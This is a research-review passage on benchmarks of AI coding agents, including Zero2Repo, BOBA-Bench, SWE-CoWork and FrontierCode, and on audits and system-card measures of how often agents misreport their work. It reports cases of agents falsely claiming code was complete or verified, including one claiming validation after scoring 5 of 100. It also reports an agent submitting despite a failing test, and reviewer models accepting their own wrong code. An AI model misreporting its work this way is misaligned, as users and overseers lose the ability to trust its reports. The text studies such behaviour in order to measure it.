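|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports that assert completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Reports that admit partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All nine contradicted reports claimed completion, and none were among the 21 that admitted problems. If the nine had been spread at random among the 61 reports, the chance of this would be under 2%. Part of the pattern comes from the audit's design, because it looked for false claims of completion and reports that admit failure make fewer of them. Still, it seems reasonable to believe an agent's admission that something doesn't work but to check its claim that everything works.

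In four of the six cases from the building tasks, the agent said that its code worked or that it had verified it, but it had never run the final version. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its repository repair program produced the required output on both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. Even a small last edit can stop a program from starting, though it may have seemed too minor to need another test.

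The other two reports contradicted results the coding agent had already received. Qwen3.6 wrote that its web-research agent was complete and validated and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, the grader had given it 5 out of 100 on both example cases and reported that none of the citations matched.

The 31 claims of completion that the records did not contradict do not guarantee that the software works well. Wang and colleagues did not count a report as unsupported just because the product failed hidden tests, since the agent couldn't have known about the failure. Products of the building tasks averaged 11.2 out of 100 on those tests. Eleven runs scored at least 90 on the example cases that the agents could see but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones, so an agent could truthfully report good test results for a product that hardly worked.

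That rule also helps explain why only 15% of these reports were unfaithful, compared with 37% in the developer sessions. Wang and colleagues required the records to contradict a claim, whereas Yang and colleagues counted claims that went further than the evidence.

The software that an agent produces can also overstate its results. In a third set of tasks, the coding agents added features to existing agents, and 33 runs delivered a modified version. In 13 of those, the modified agent reported results that its own logs or files contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, but the records showed that it had never applied the change.

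### What Anthropic measures before release

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It includes two measures of false reports about completed work.

The first, "Lying about its own work", comes from the model's training. An automated classifier reads training episodes and flags those in which the final report contradicts what the model did. Anthropic designed it to flag only clear-cut cases. On training tasks the models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, the two oldest models in the comparison. The rate was between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

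These rates are far lower than 37%, but they measure something much narrower. If an agent passed a test with a mock and then promised that the real program would start, that might not count as a clear-cut lie. The tasks also differ, since they come from training rather than from developers asking for changes to their own projects.

The second measure comes from about 4,100 test sessions in which one model plays out a scenario with Claude and another scores Claude's behaviour. One score covers false completion claims, which Anthropic defines as saying that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Mythos 5.1 made such claims less often than earlier models. The absolute level of this score means little because it covers sessions on every subject, including many with no task to complete. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

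A third figure comes second-hand from Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a marketing agency's post about Anthropic's June system card. The post puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Even if those numbers are right, the 65.2% rate probably comes from a test designed to encourage the model to hide a problem.

Sonnet 4.6 thus has a rate of 0.46% on one measure and 65.2% on another. A percentage for how often a model misreports its work means very little without a description of the test. Comparisons between models are more informative, and both sets of figures favour the newer models. But the figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the developer sessions that outside researchers examined mostly predate the newer ones. Labelling a new random sample of reports by the same rules would show whether developers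 have seen the same improvement.

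## Zero2Repo: building whole repositories against hidden tests

The records of a coding session can show that an agent's report goes too far, but they can't show how much of the requested software works. Measuring that takes a fixed list of requirements and a set of tests the agent can't see. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that applies this method to whole repositories. The best agent completed 15 of its 17 projects. Across all the agents, more than half of the runs failed, but many of the failures missed only a few tests. (The authors are a different team from those of *Done, But Still Working* and the study of unfaithful work reports, whose first authors are also called Yang.)

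### From an empty folder to a verdict

Each task comes from a real open-source project. One is based on tomli, a Python library that reads configuration files in a format called TOML. A language model describes what the original project does, and Yang and colleagues give the task a neutral name, in this case Tomlparse. A run then works as follows:

1. The agent starts in a container with an empty folder. The programming language and the libraries the project needs are already installed.
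2. It reads two files. The requirements document describes what the software must do, including unusual inputs and errors. The interface contract fixes the names, arguments, results and error types through which the tests will use the software. The agent decides everything else, such as how to divide up the code.
3. It works for up to two hours, with no limit on the number of commands. It can write its own tests, but it can't see the hidden ones, reach GitHub or install the original project.
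4. To submit, it writes one exact line into a particular file. If the session ends without that file, the run fails and the hidden tests never run.
5. The benchmark's runner copies the folder into a fresh container with no network access, adds the hidden tests and runs them. It doesn't build or repair anything first.
6. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The final score is the share of tasks solved.

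Under all-or-nothing scoring, weak tests would pass an incomplete project, and faulty tests would fail a good one. Yang and colleagues therefore require an adapted version of the original project to pass every test, and deliberately broken or empty versions to fail. Their reviews before release still found mistakes, including a case where the tests accepted a program that broke a rule in its requirements.

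### The decimal converter

One requirement for Tomlparse concerns numbers with a decimal point. Computers usually store these in binary, which can't represent 0.1 exactly, so the stored value is about 0.1000000000000000056. That is close enough for most purposes, but these small errors can add up in financial software, so Python also has a `Decimal` type that stores 0.1 exactly.

The requirement is that users can supply a converter, such as `Decimal`, for these numbers. The interface contract says how:

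```python
tomlparse.loads(s, *, parse_float=float)
```

Suppose a file contains `price = 0.1` and `quantity = 3`, and the user passes `Decimal` as the converter. The price should become exactly `Decimal("0.1")`, and the quantity should remain an integer.

An agent could easily write code that converts the text "0.1" to a binary floating-point number before passing it to `Decimal`. The converter would run and return the right type, but the value would be about 0.1000000000000000056, so the hidden test would fail. A stub that accepts a converter but ignores it would also fail, even though it would have the right name and arguments and a README could list the feature.

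In the unusual case where the converter returns a list or a dictionary, the program must raise a value error other than the one it uses for invalid TOML. An agent that missed only this rule would score zero, even though its TOML reader would suit nearly everyone.

### What the agents delivered

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models in 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness solved 15 of the 17 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 in the OpenCode harness solved 14. Two configurations solved only one task each.

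The 15 completed projects included versions of Click, a popular library for building command-line tools, and Git LFS, which stores large files for Git. Together, the 17 runs took GPT-6 Astra 4 hours and 13 minutes and cost about $81, or roughly 15 minutes and $5 per repository. These results are strong evidence that a leading agent can deliver a complete repository of this kind when the requirements are precise.

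Its two failures were also close. It passed 505 of 507 tests for a library that handles YAML, another configuration-file format, and 308 of 320 for a navigation filter, which no configuration completed.

The next table shows what happened in all 306 runs.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---:|
| Passed every hidden test | 134 |
| Failed, but passed at least 90% | 95 |
| Passed less than 90% | 26 |
| Reached the two-hour limit | 28 |
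| Ended without a submission | 19 |
| Hit a token limit, or the tests were interrupted | 4 |

Of the 172 failures, 121 have a full set of test results and 51 do not. All 19 runs that ended without a submission came from four configurations, and the two weakest accounted for 14 of those runs.

### How scoring changes the picture

Only 44% of the runs passed every test. The share rises to 51% if passing 99% of the tests is enough, to 70% at a pass mark of 95%, and to 75% at 90%. The software is the same in each case, so how reliable the agents appear depends on the pass mark.

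The choice of measure can also change which agent looks better. The table compares tasks solved with the average share of hidden tests passed, calculated from the paper's results for each task. Every run by the configurations shown has a full verdict.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 15 of 17 (88%) | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 11 of 17 (65%) | 99.5% |
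| GPT-6 Sol in Codex | 9 of 17 (53%) | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode | 7 of 17 (41%) | 95.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol in OpenCode | 6 of 17 (35%) | 93.9% |

GPT-6 Sol completed more projects in Codex than in OpenCode but passed a smaller share of the tests, mainly because its Git LFS project in Codex passed only 150 of 498 tests. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were almost level on tests passed, but GPT-6 Astra completed four more projects.

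Two configurations can also solve the same number of tasks but fail the others for different reasons. GPT-6 Sol in OpenCode and Qwen3.8 Max each solved six of the 17 tasks. GPT-6 Sol submitted something for every task and usually came close. Qwen produced nothing to test in 11 runs, ten of them because time ran out, and its other six projects passed every test. More time might help Qwen a great deal, but GPT-6 Sol needs to check its work against the requirements more carefully.

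All-or-nothing scoring becomes harsher as a project grows. Suppose an agent gets each requirement right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that a project has no mistakes is then:

- 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% with 20 requirements
- 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% with 100 requirements

Real mistakes aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can break several features. But the calculation shows why a high average and a low completion rate can occur together.

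Partial scoring has a different weakness, because the penalty for a missing feature depends on how many tests cover it. If the invoicing program had 200 hidden tests and only four covered PDF export, a version with the stub could score 98%. All-or-nothing scoring would give that version zero, the same score as an empty folder.

Neither number shows which features listed in a README are missing. Results for each feature would be more useful, and a newer benchmark, *NL2Repo-Pro* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is organised by feature. Its 150 tasks are based on libraries with a median of 74,000 lines of code, and every feature has a separate specification. Qi and colleagues give the same two reasons for this design: a single verdict doesn't show how much of a project works, and a test pass rate can overstate it.

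### What Zero2Repo leaves out

Zero2Repo's 17 tasks are too few for fine comparisons. Nine are in Python, and no other language has more than two. Each configuration has only one run per task. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in Codex and 12 in OpenCode, but it solved the YAML library task only in OpenCode. Some of the gap between the two harnesses is probably luck.

Scores can fall sharply when a model must succeed on every run. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 changes to existing projects. Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3% with partial credit, but on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs. Pigott chose difficult tasks, so models may do better on ordinary work.

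Models may also have solved some tasks from memory. Yang and colleagues deliberately based the first 11 tasks on well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training, and changing the names doesn't stop a model from recognising a project and recalling its code. The configurations solved 51% of those 11 tasks on average but only 31% of the other six. Memory could explain the gap, but so could difficulty or language, since eight of the first 11 tasks are in Python and only one of the last six is.

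The instructions are also much better than most users would write. The requirements for Tomlparse describe the converter's normal behaviour, its limits and several ways to implement it incorrectly. A person asking for the invoicing program might write only "add PDF export".

Reading TOML is also a task with clear right answers. Agents do far worse when the product's task requires judgement. In the AgentSWE study by Wang and colleagues, coding agents built other agents, and even the best averaged 19.1 out of 100 on new cases.

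Zero2Repo barely tests installation, unlike the clean-environment studies of generated projects. The fresh container already has the same libraries as the agent's container, so a project could leave a library off its dependency list and still pass. The runner also skips installation and build commands, so it doesn't test whether the project's own instructions work. It does discard anything the agent installed outside its folder, which would catch some mistakes.

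The benchmark doesn't check the README, so a project could pass every test with a README that listed features nobody had asked for or written, or with no README at all. The 15 solved tasks show that GPT-6 Astra can do what it was asked to do, but not that it describes its own work accurately.

### Python libraries, web services and translations

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a requirements document and an empty folder. Its 104 tasks are Python libraries, and the score for each is the share of the original project's tests that pass. If some test files fail to load, the others still run, so one broken import doesn't reduce the score to zero.

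In December 2025 the best average score was 40.2%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, which completed only three of the 104 libraries. The older Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 37.0% but completed five, the most of any model. GPT-5 did poorly partly because it kept stopping to wait for a user, and in 84.5% of the tasks it never declared the work finished. These models are now at least a year old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

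Ding and colleagues found that changing the harness moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by only about one percentage point, and concluded that the model matters far more than the harness. Zero2Repo's results seem to conflict with this, since GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each completed three fewer tasks when the harness changed. But both models' average share of tests passed changed by less than 0.2 points, so much of the disagreement may come from the scoring.

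NL2Repo-Bench doesn't measure documentation either. When an original project's build settings required a README, Ding and colleagues removed the requirement or supplied a placeholder file. This is reasonable in a test of code, but an agent could leave out the README without affecting its result.

*RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by giving the agent a README and asking for the software it describes. The 30 test projects are web services in Python or Java, which other programs use by sending requests to endpoints, addresses that each perform one function, such as creating an account. The study measures whether the code covers the endpoints in the README, whether the service starts, and whether it behaves correctly on the first attempt (Pass@1). The table gives the Python results from early 2026 for four tools, all using Claude.

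| Tool | Endpoints covered | Services that started | Pass@1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GitHub Copilot | 69.6% | 95.5% | 23.7% |
| Cursor | 73.9% | 68.2% | 22.2% |
| Antigravity | 60.0% | 13.6% | 19.2% |
| MetaGPT | 73.0% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

MetaGPT covered about as many endpoints as Cursor, but few of its services started and hardly any worked. With a small Qwen model it covered 60% of the endpoints although none of its services started, so the coverage figure apparently counts code that is present, even if it doesn't run. Peng and colleagues describe such projects as broad skeletons that fail to start. Searching the code for each endpoint in the README would give a far better impression of these projects than trying to use them.

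The Antigravity figures are puzzling, since a service normally has to start before it can pass a test. The measures may use different units. For example, one may count whole services and another single tests. The newest models would probably do better on all three.

Some projects also have few tests. One, called Synapse, presumably after the reference Matrix homeserver, has ten endpoints and five tests. Five tests couldn't establish much about event authorisation or state resolution, the parts missing from Cloudflare's server.

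In some failed runs, Cursor with the older model GPT-4.1 appeared to generate a project successfully but saved no files. Peng and colleagues blame the connection between the model and its tools. This is an extreme example of work being reported as finished when none of it exists, but it is easy to detect by opening the project folder.

RepoZero, another 2026 benchmark, has agents reproduce existing software in a different programming language. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the agent starts with a specification of the original's functions and an empty folder, and is scored on whether its version returns the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. This avoids having to write out the expected outputs by hand, but it doesn't work for a new product, where there is no original to copy and somebody first has to decide what the right outputs are.

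### SWE-CoWork: requirements scattered around an office

In most of these benchmarks, the agent receives all its requirements at the start. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) hides many of them among 26 simulated colleagues and their workplace records. Its 101 assignments are changes to real projects. The agent starts with a brief handoff and must find out what people want, resolve contradictions, and write and test the code.

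The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests that had failed before the work began, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German news report on the study, lists eight completed assignments for GPT-6 Astra, seven for Claude Opus 5.5, and no more than one for any other model.

Missing information was only part of the problem. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, its share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but it completed no more assignments than before. The same was true of a weaker model, Seed Evolving.

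This contrasts sharply with GPT-6 Astra's 15 out of 17 on Zero2Repo. One reason may be the size of the SWE-CoWork tasks. KIberblick reports that a typical reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files. The agent also has to fit its work into somebody else's code. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference matters.

The study traced individual requirements through Opus 5.5's runs. The model sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. On 450 occasions, according to KIberblick, colleagues asked the model to wait, and in 153 of these it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement the agent already knew about.

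At the end, the agent writes a handoff note listing what it has done. Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as complete, and 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. This share of claimed features that don't work is close to what a reader of a README wants to know. The agent may not have known about the failures, since the tests were hidden. The figure is for one model, and another language model played the colleagues, who may have been more or less helpful than real people.

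Other work also shows a gap between partial and complete success. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that the payment company Stripe tested agents on adding its service to other software. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. The lower figure probably matters more to a shop owner, because a payment integration that is 78% right could still charge a customer twice.

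### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code can pass every test and still be unwelcome, for example because it duplicates something the project already has. In June 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark designed to assess whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and set the grading criteria, which cover correctness, test quality, code style and whether the change stays within its scope (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

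The scoring combines partial and all-or-nothing credit. A solution gets zero if it fails any blocker, meaning a criterion whose failure would make a maintainer refuse the change. The other criteria add up to a weighted score, so a small lapse in style lowers the score without erasing credit for the rest. For this report's invoicing program, a sensible maintainer would make working PDF export a blocker and treat a badly named variable as a minor fault.

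Version 2.0 followed in October with larger tasks and more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning that the agent meets requirements the prompt doesn't state but a careful developer would infer. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. A test written only from the prompt would miss the second bug.

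Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The other models in the comparison scored below 30%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These percentages are average weighted scores, not the share of changes that maintainers would accept.

Human work doesn't always meet the standard either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition uses a reference solution that differs from the change the real project accepted, and its reviews often found cases the original changes had missed. In one of those changes, an agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers.

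## BOBA-Bench: twenty requests in a row on the same codebase

Zero2Repo ends when an agent submits the first complete version of a project, but users usually keep asking for changes. A user of the invoicing program might ask for PDF export on Monday, a new tax rate on Tuesday and a search page on Wednesday. If the PDF export is a stub and nobody notices, the agent adds the later features to a program that is already faulty.

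In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models on 280 chains, each a series of 20 requests. On average, the models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but their code passed every test at the end of 51% of the chains.

### From commit history to chains

The requests come from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects:

1. A program groups consecutive commits that change both code and tests. A group counts as a request only when the developers' code turns at least one of its new tests from failing to passing.
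2. A language model writes a specification from the new tests, the commit messages and any linked discussions. It doesn't see the developers' code.
3. Models from three different companies compare the specification with the tests, and it stays in the benchmark only if all three find it sufficient.
4. Twenty consecutive requests form a chain. The developers' own changes must pass the tests at every step.

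A typical request is modest. The developers changed a median of 73 lines in three files, and the specification has about 490 words.

The agent gets each request in a fresh conversation, with the code as the previous request left it. It can read the commit history but has no memory of its earlier work. After it submits, a separate container runs the hidden tests for this request and all the earlier ones. The agent is not told the result or that more requests will follow. A request counts as a silent miss if its own hidden tests fail, and as a regression if a test that passed before it fails afterward. The next request follows in either case.

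### Four completion rates

| What is counted | What success requires | Average | Range by model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Requests taken one at a time | The agent starts from working code and passes the request's tests | 95% | 93–97% |
| Requests within a chain | The request's tests pass, and no earlier request's test is still failing | 74% | 66–84% |
| Chains complete at the end | After request 20, the code passes every test that still applies | 51% | 39–67% |
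| Chains without any failure | The chain is complete, with no silent miss or regression at any step | 39% | 28–56% |

The range in the first row is for requests on the developers' own code. The last two rows are averages over eight attempts at each chain. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 66.7% of the chains and getting through 55.8% without any failure. The older Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rates, 39.2% and 27.5%.

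If the agent leaves the PDF stub at request 5 and never fixes it, the second row counts it against the 15 later requests too, even if the agent does all of them perfectly. Across the ten models, 8.6% of requests brought a new failure, and another 18.3% fell short only because of an old one. Most of the drop from 95% to 74% therefore comes from old, unrepaired failures.

### A 4.5% failure rate, twenty times

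Suppose an agent gets each request wrong 4.5% of the time. The chance that it gets through 20 requests without a failure is:

0.955²⁰ ≈ 0.40

That is almost exactly the observed average. The calculation also works for individual models. Opus 5.5 fails about 2.8% of requests on chains with no earlier failure, which predicts that 57% of chains will have no failures. On its first attempts, 56% had none. For Opus 4.8, a rate of about 6% predicts 29%, and the result was 27.5%. The rate isn't perfectly constant (GPT-6 Astra's rose from 3.3% in the first five requests to 6.7% in the last five), but a constant rate describes the totals well.

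An error rate of 4.5% per request is therefore enough to explain the 39%. A human developer who made errors at that rate and was never told about them would do no better, although Cuadron and Gupta didn't test people on the chains.

Some chains recover after a failure, so more of them are complete at the end than were free of failures throughout. But recovery is uncommon. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again, and about a fifth of the chains that broke had recovered by request 20.

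### Who wrote the code, and whether it was right

Later requests might fail because agents write code that is hard to build on, or because the earlier code contains mistakes. An ordinary chain of requests mixes these possible causes, so Cuadron and Gupta tested them separately.

BOBA-Bench also tested whether it matters who wrote the existing code. Models got the same request on two versions of a project, one with earlier features written by the developers and the other with those features written by the model, which retried each one until it passed its hidden tests. Across 11 models, the success rate on the agent's version ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher, and averaged one point lower. The difference was statistically clear for only three models. Agent code that had passed the tests was therefore nearly as good a base for new work as human code.

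This comparison leaves out the hardest projects, because a project was included for a model only if the model got the earlier requests right. Depending on the model, this excluded 40 to 64 of the 140 projects.

To test the effect of mistakes, BOBA-Bench let models continue after a silent miss and counted only failures of the next request's own tests. The table gives the failure rates for the three models with the best control.

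| Starting point for the next request | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model's code after a verified success | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| The model's code after a silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| The developers' code, for the same requests as after a miss | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

Requests that follow a miss tend to be harder, so comparing the first two rows would exaggerate the effect. The last two rows give a fair comparison. Fable 5 failed 1.7 times as often on its own faulty code as on the developers' code, GPT-6 Astra about twice as often, and Kimi K3 more than four times as often. Fable 5's difference could be due to chance.

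The reason for this is less certain. The gap was no smaller for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra when the next request didn't touch the faulty code, and only somewhat smaller for Kimi K3, even though one would expect a mistake to matter less then. These estimates are imprecise because there were few such requests. Starting a fresh conversation on the same faulty code didn't help, so a confused conversation is not a good explanation.

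The doubled failure rate also affects the headline 51% less than the paper's title suggests. One unrepaired failure makes a chain incomplete, so most of the extra failures occur in chains that would have been incomplete anyway. They matter more to the project's owner, who has to find several faults instead of one.

### Breaking a feature that already worked

In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure included a regression. Most of these regressions broke something the agent had added for an earlier request.

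One example comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels a programmer writes above a function. Each one, used alone, had to turn the function into a command. GPT-5.6 wrote them correctly. Request 9 asked for a way to use all three on the same function.

In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 looked through the history for behaviour it should preserve. It saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then redesigned them, and two of the three no longer worked alone. All 41 tests the agent could see for that part of the library passed, and it submitted the work as complete. The new feature passed its hidden test, but two hidden tests from request 8 now failed, and they were still failing at the end of the chain. Four other models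 broke the same tests on their first attempt, and five did not.

If the agent had described the decorators in the README after request 8, the README would have become false at request 9 without anybody editing it. BOBA-Bench doesn't examine documentation, but a feature list that grows with each request seems particularly prone to this error. In 38.5% of first failures, all the new request's tests passed and only older behaviour broke, so a user who tried just the new feature would have found nothing wrong.

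The agents used a test runner before 97% of submissions, but a passing run hardly changed the risk of a silent miss, which was 8.3% after a passing run and 8.6% across all submissions. In at least 43 of 300 sampled silent misses, the agent saw a test fail and submitted anyway, and the same test later failed in grading.

The benchmark's design makes regressions more likely than in a well-run project. Developers normally add tests with each feature, and those tests fail if a later change breaks it. In BOBA-Bench, agents are instructed not to modify tests and cannot see the tests for earlier requests. In a separate experiment on verified code, Cuadron and Gupta left those earlier tests in the project. Success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, from about 93–95%, which eliminated most of the failures. Part of the gain may have come from names and conventions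 that the tests revealed. But if good tests cut the failure rate to 2% per request, about 67% of 20-request chains would have no failures, instead of 40%.

### Asking another model to review the work

Many teams use a second model to review an agent's code. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta collected 1,090 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models reviewed the full set. They could read the specification, run the code and write tests, but didn't know which model wrote the code.

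The models judged implementations correctly 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Kimi K3, the two GLM models and the four Claude models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. They also accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models'.

The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. About 9% of the submissions in the chains were wrong. At that rate, if it reviewed 100 submissions, it would reject about two wrong ones and seven correct ones, so most of its rejections would be mistaken.

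The test was hard because every wrong implementation had already satisfied the agent that wrote it. A reviewer would presumably do better on a random sample that included obvious mistakes, but a team would need a reviewer for the hard cases.

### What "verification failed" achieves

In the repair experiment, after each failed request the agent received a message that outside verification had failed, with no details of what was wrong. It then got one attempt at a repair, in a fresh conversation with the original specification, before the next request arrived. The agent got no repair attempt if request 20 failed.

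Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, which went from 46% to 69%. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as on code that had been right from the start. However, agents may have repaired mainly the easier mistakes, which might have done less harm even if left alone.

The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point. The share rose for every model, by 3 to 9 percentage points, and the average went from about 35% to 41%. For six of the ten models, the increase was small enough to be chance. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the increase to the fresh conversation, because the agent has to work out again how its own code works before it can fix it.

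Opus 5.5 repaired more of its failures when the feedback was more precise. It repaired 44.5% in one attempt when the message named the failing tests, compared with 16.8% in one attempt and 28.8% after four with the bare message. The more precise message also led it to break a working test more often, in 12.0% of repair attempts instead of 7.2%.

False alarms can cancel the benefit of the messages. In a test on 100 chains where the message wrongly rejected half of Opus 5.5's correct submissions, the model's completion rate fell from 76% to 67%, about the same as with no messages.

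The message came from hidden tests that check against the right answer. Cuadron and Gupta argue that anyone who runs the software can tell that something is wrong, and advise users to try each feature before asking for the next. This sensible advice would catch the stubbed PDF export, but it wouldn't have caught the broken decorators in cleo unless the user had also retried the features from request 8. By request 20 there would be 19 earlier features to retry, which is better done with automated tests.

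### Model-written specifications and small projects

Flaws in the benchmark probably caused some of the failures. Language models wrote and checked all the specifications, and no person has yet reviewed a sample of them. One model examined the failed requests and another reran the doubtful ones. They attributed 795 of 4,787 failures, about one in six, to a test that was stricter than its specification or conflicted with it. These labels are rough because two models given the same cases in an earlier check agreed on the cause only 55% of the time. If faulty tests also caused one in six first failures, the true failure rate would be 3.75% rather than 4.5%, and about 47% of chains would have no failures.

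The results are also hard to reconcile with an early check, in which two models, starting from correct code, failed to solve a fifth of the specifications in up to 16 attempts. In the chains, models passed those requests only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the ones solved in the check. The team later rewrote nearly a quarter of all the specifications, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

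The projects are small and all in Python. The median project had 424 lines of code at the start of its first chain. Only 29% of the requests clearly depended on something the previous request had introduced, although 73% depended on some earlier one.

The main results use a single harness, mini-swe-agent. Four models repeated 58 chains in three other harnesses, and none completed more chains than it had in mini-swe-agent. In five of the 12 model-harness combinations, the model completed clearly fewer. This suggests that the choice of harness doesn't explain the failures, at least among harnesses that give the agent no outside check.

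### Other tests with successive requests

Two other benchmarks from late 2026 also find that one failure tends to follow another, and their gaps are much larger.

| Benchmark | Requests per task | Success after a success | Success after a failure | Tasks completed by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BOBA-Bench | 20 | 93% | 84% | 67% |
| *FeatureArc* | 2–10 | 70% | 23% | 49% |
| *Multi-step SWE* | 5–15 | 70% | 14% | 19% |

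The BOBA-Bench row counts only new failures, in code with and without an older failure. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, usually retest earlier behaviour at each step, so an old fault alone can make a new step fail. In *FeatureArc*, every request extends the same feature, so the new code relies more directly on the old. Unlike BOBA-Bench, neither of these benchmarks runs the same later steps from correct code, so some of their gap must come from hard tasks and weak agents.

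The steps in *Multi-step SWE* are also harder. One step can involve upgrading a Lua interpreter to the next version of the language, with two to four hours allowed. The agents that failed seldom ran out of time. In 52% of failed steps, they reported the step as complete and named no gap. Of all the steps reported as complete with no problem named, 57% had failed, compared with 65% of steps overall. Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, with corresponding failure rates of 26% and 43%.

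Regressions were more common in BOBA-Bench than in *FeatureArc*. In BOBA-Bench, a working test broke at some point in 23–43% of attempts, depending on the model. In *FeatureArc*, the finished feature failed in 7.3% of runs where every stage had passed the tests for its new behaviour. BOBA-Bench's chains are longer, which gives agents more chances to break something. Agents in *FeatureArc* also keep the same conversation throughout, so an agent in GPT-5.6's position would probably have remembered why it wrote the decorators. Even with that memory, agents that failed a stage left their earlier error unnoticed 94.9% of the time.

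*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of 100 change requests an agent handles before it fails. This measures the first failure well but leaves out what happens afterwards.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious challenge to BOBA-Bench's favourable findings on agent-written code. Its agents start with an empty folder, choose their own design and build the program in three to eight steps. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the steps, and no model completed any of the 36 problems. The agents' code also got worse as it grew. Compared with 473 human-written Python projects, it had 2.3 times the share of duplicated or needlessly long code, and twice the share of its complexity in overcomplicated functions. In one project, a model's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. Agents instructed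 to avoid such code started with cleaner code, but its quality still usually declined.

An agent can still make one more small change to clumsy code, so these results don't contradict BOBA-Bench's. The benchmarks also have different starting points. A BOBA-Bench chain begins with a project that people designed, usually with over 1,000 lines of code, and its specifications name the functions the agent must provide. In *SlopCodeBench* the agent makes those design decisions itself and has to build on the bad ones. Asking an agent for a whole new project is more like *SlopCodeBench*, so BOBA-Bench's finding that agent code is nearly as good a base as human code may not apply to such projects.
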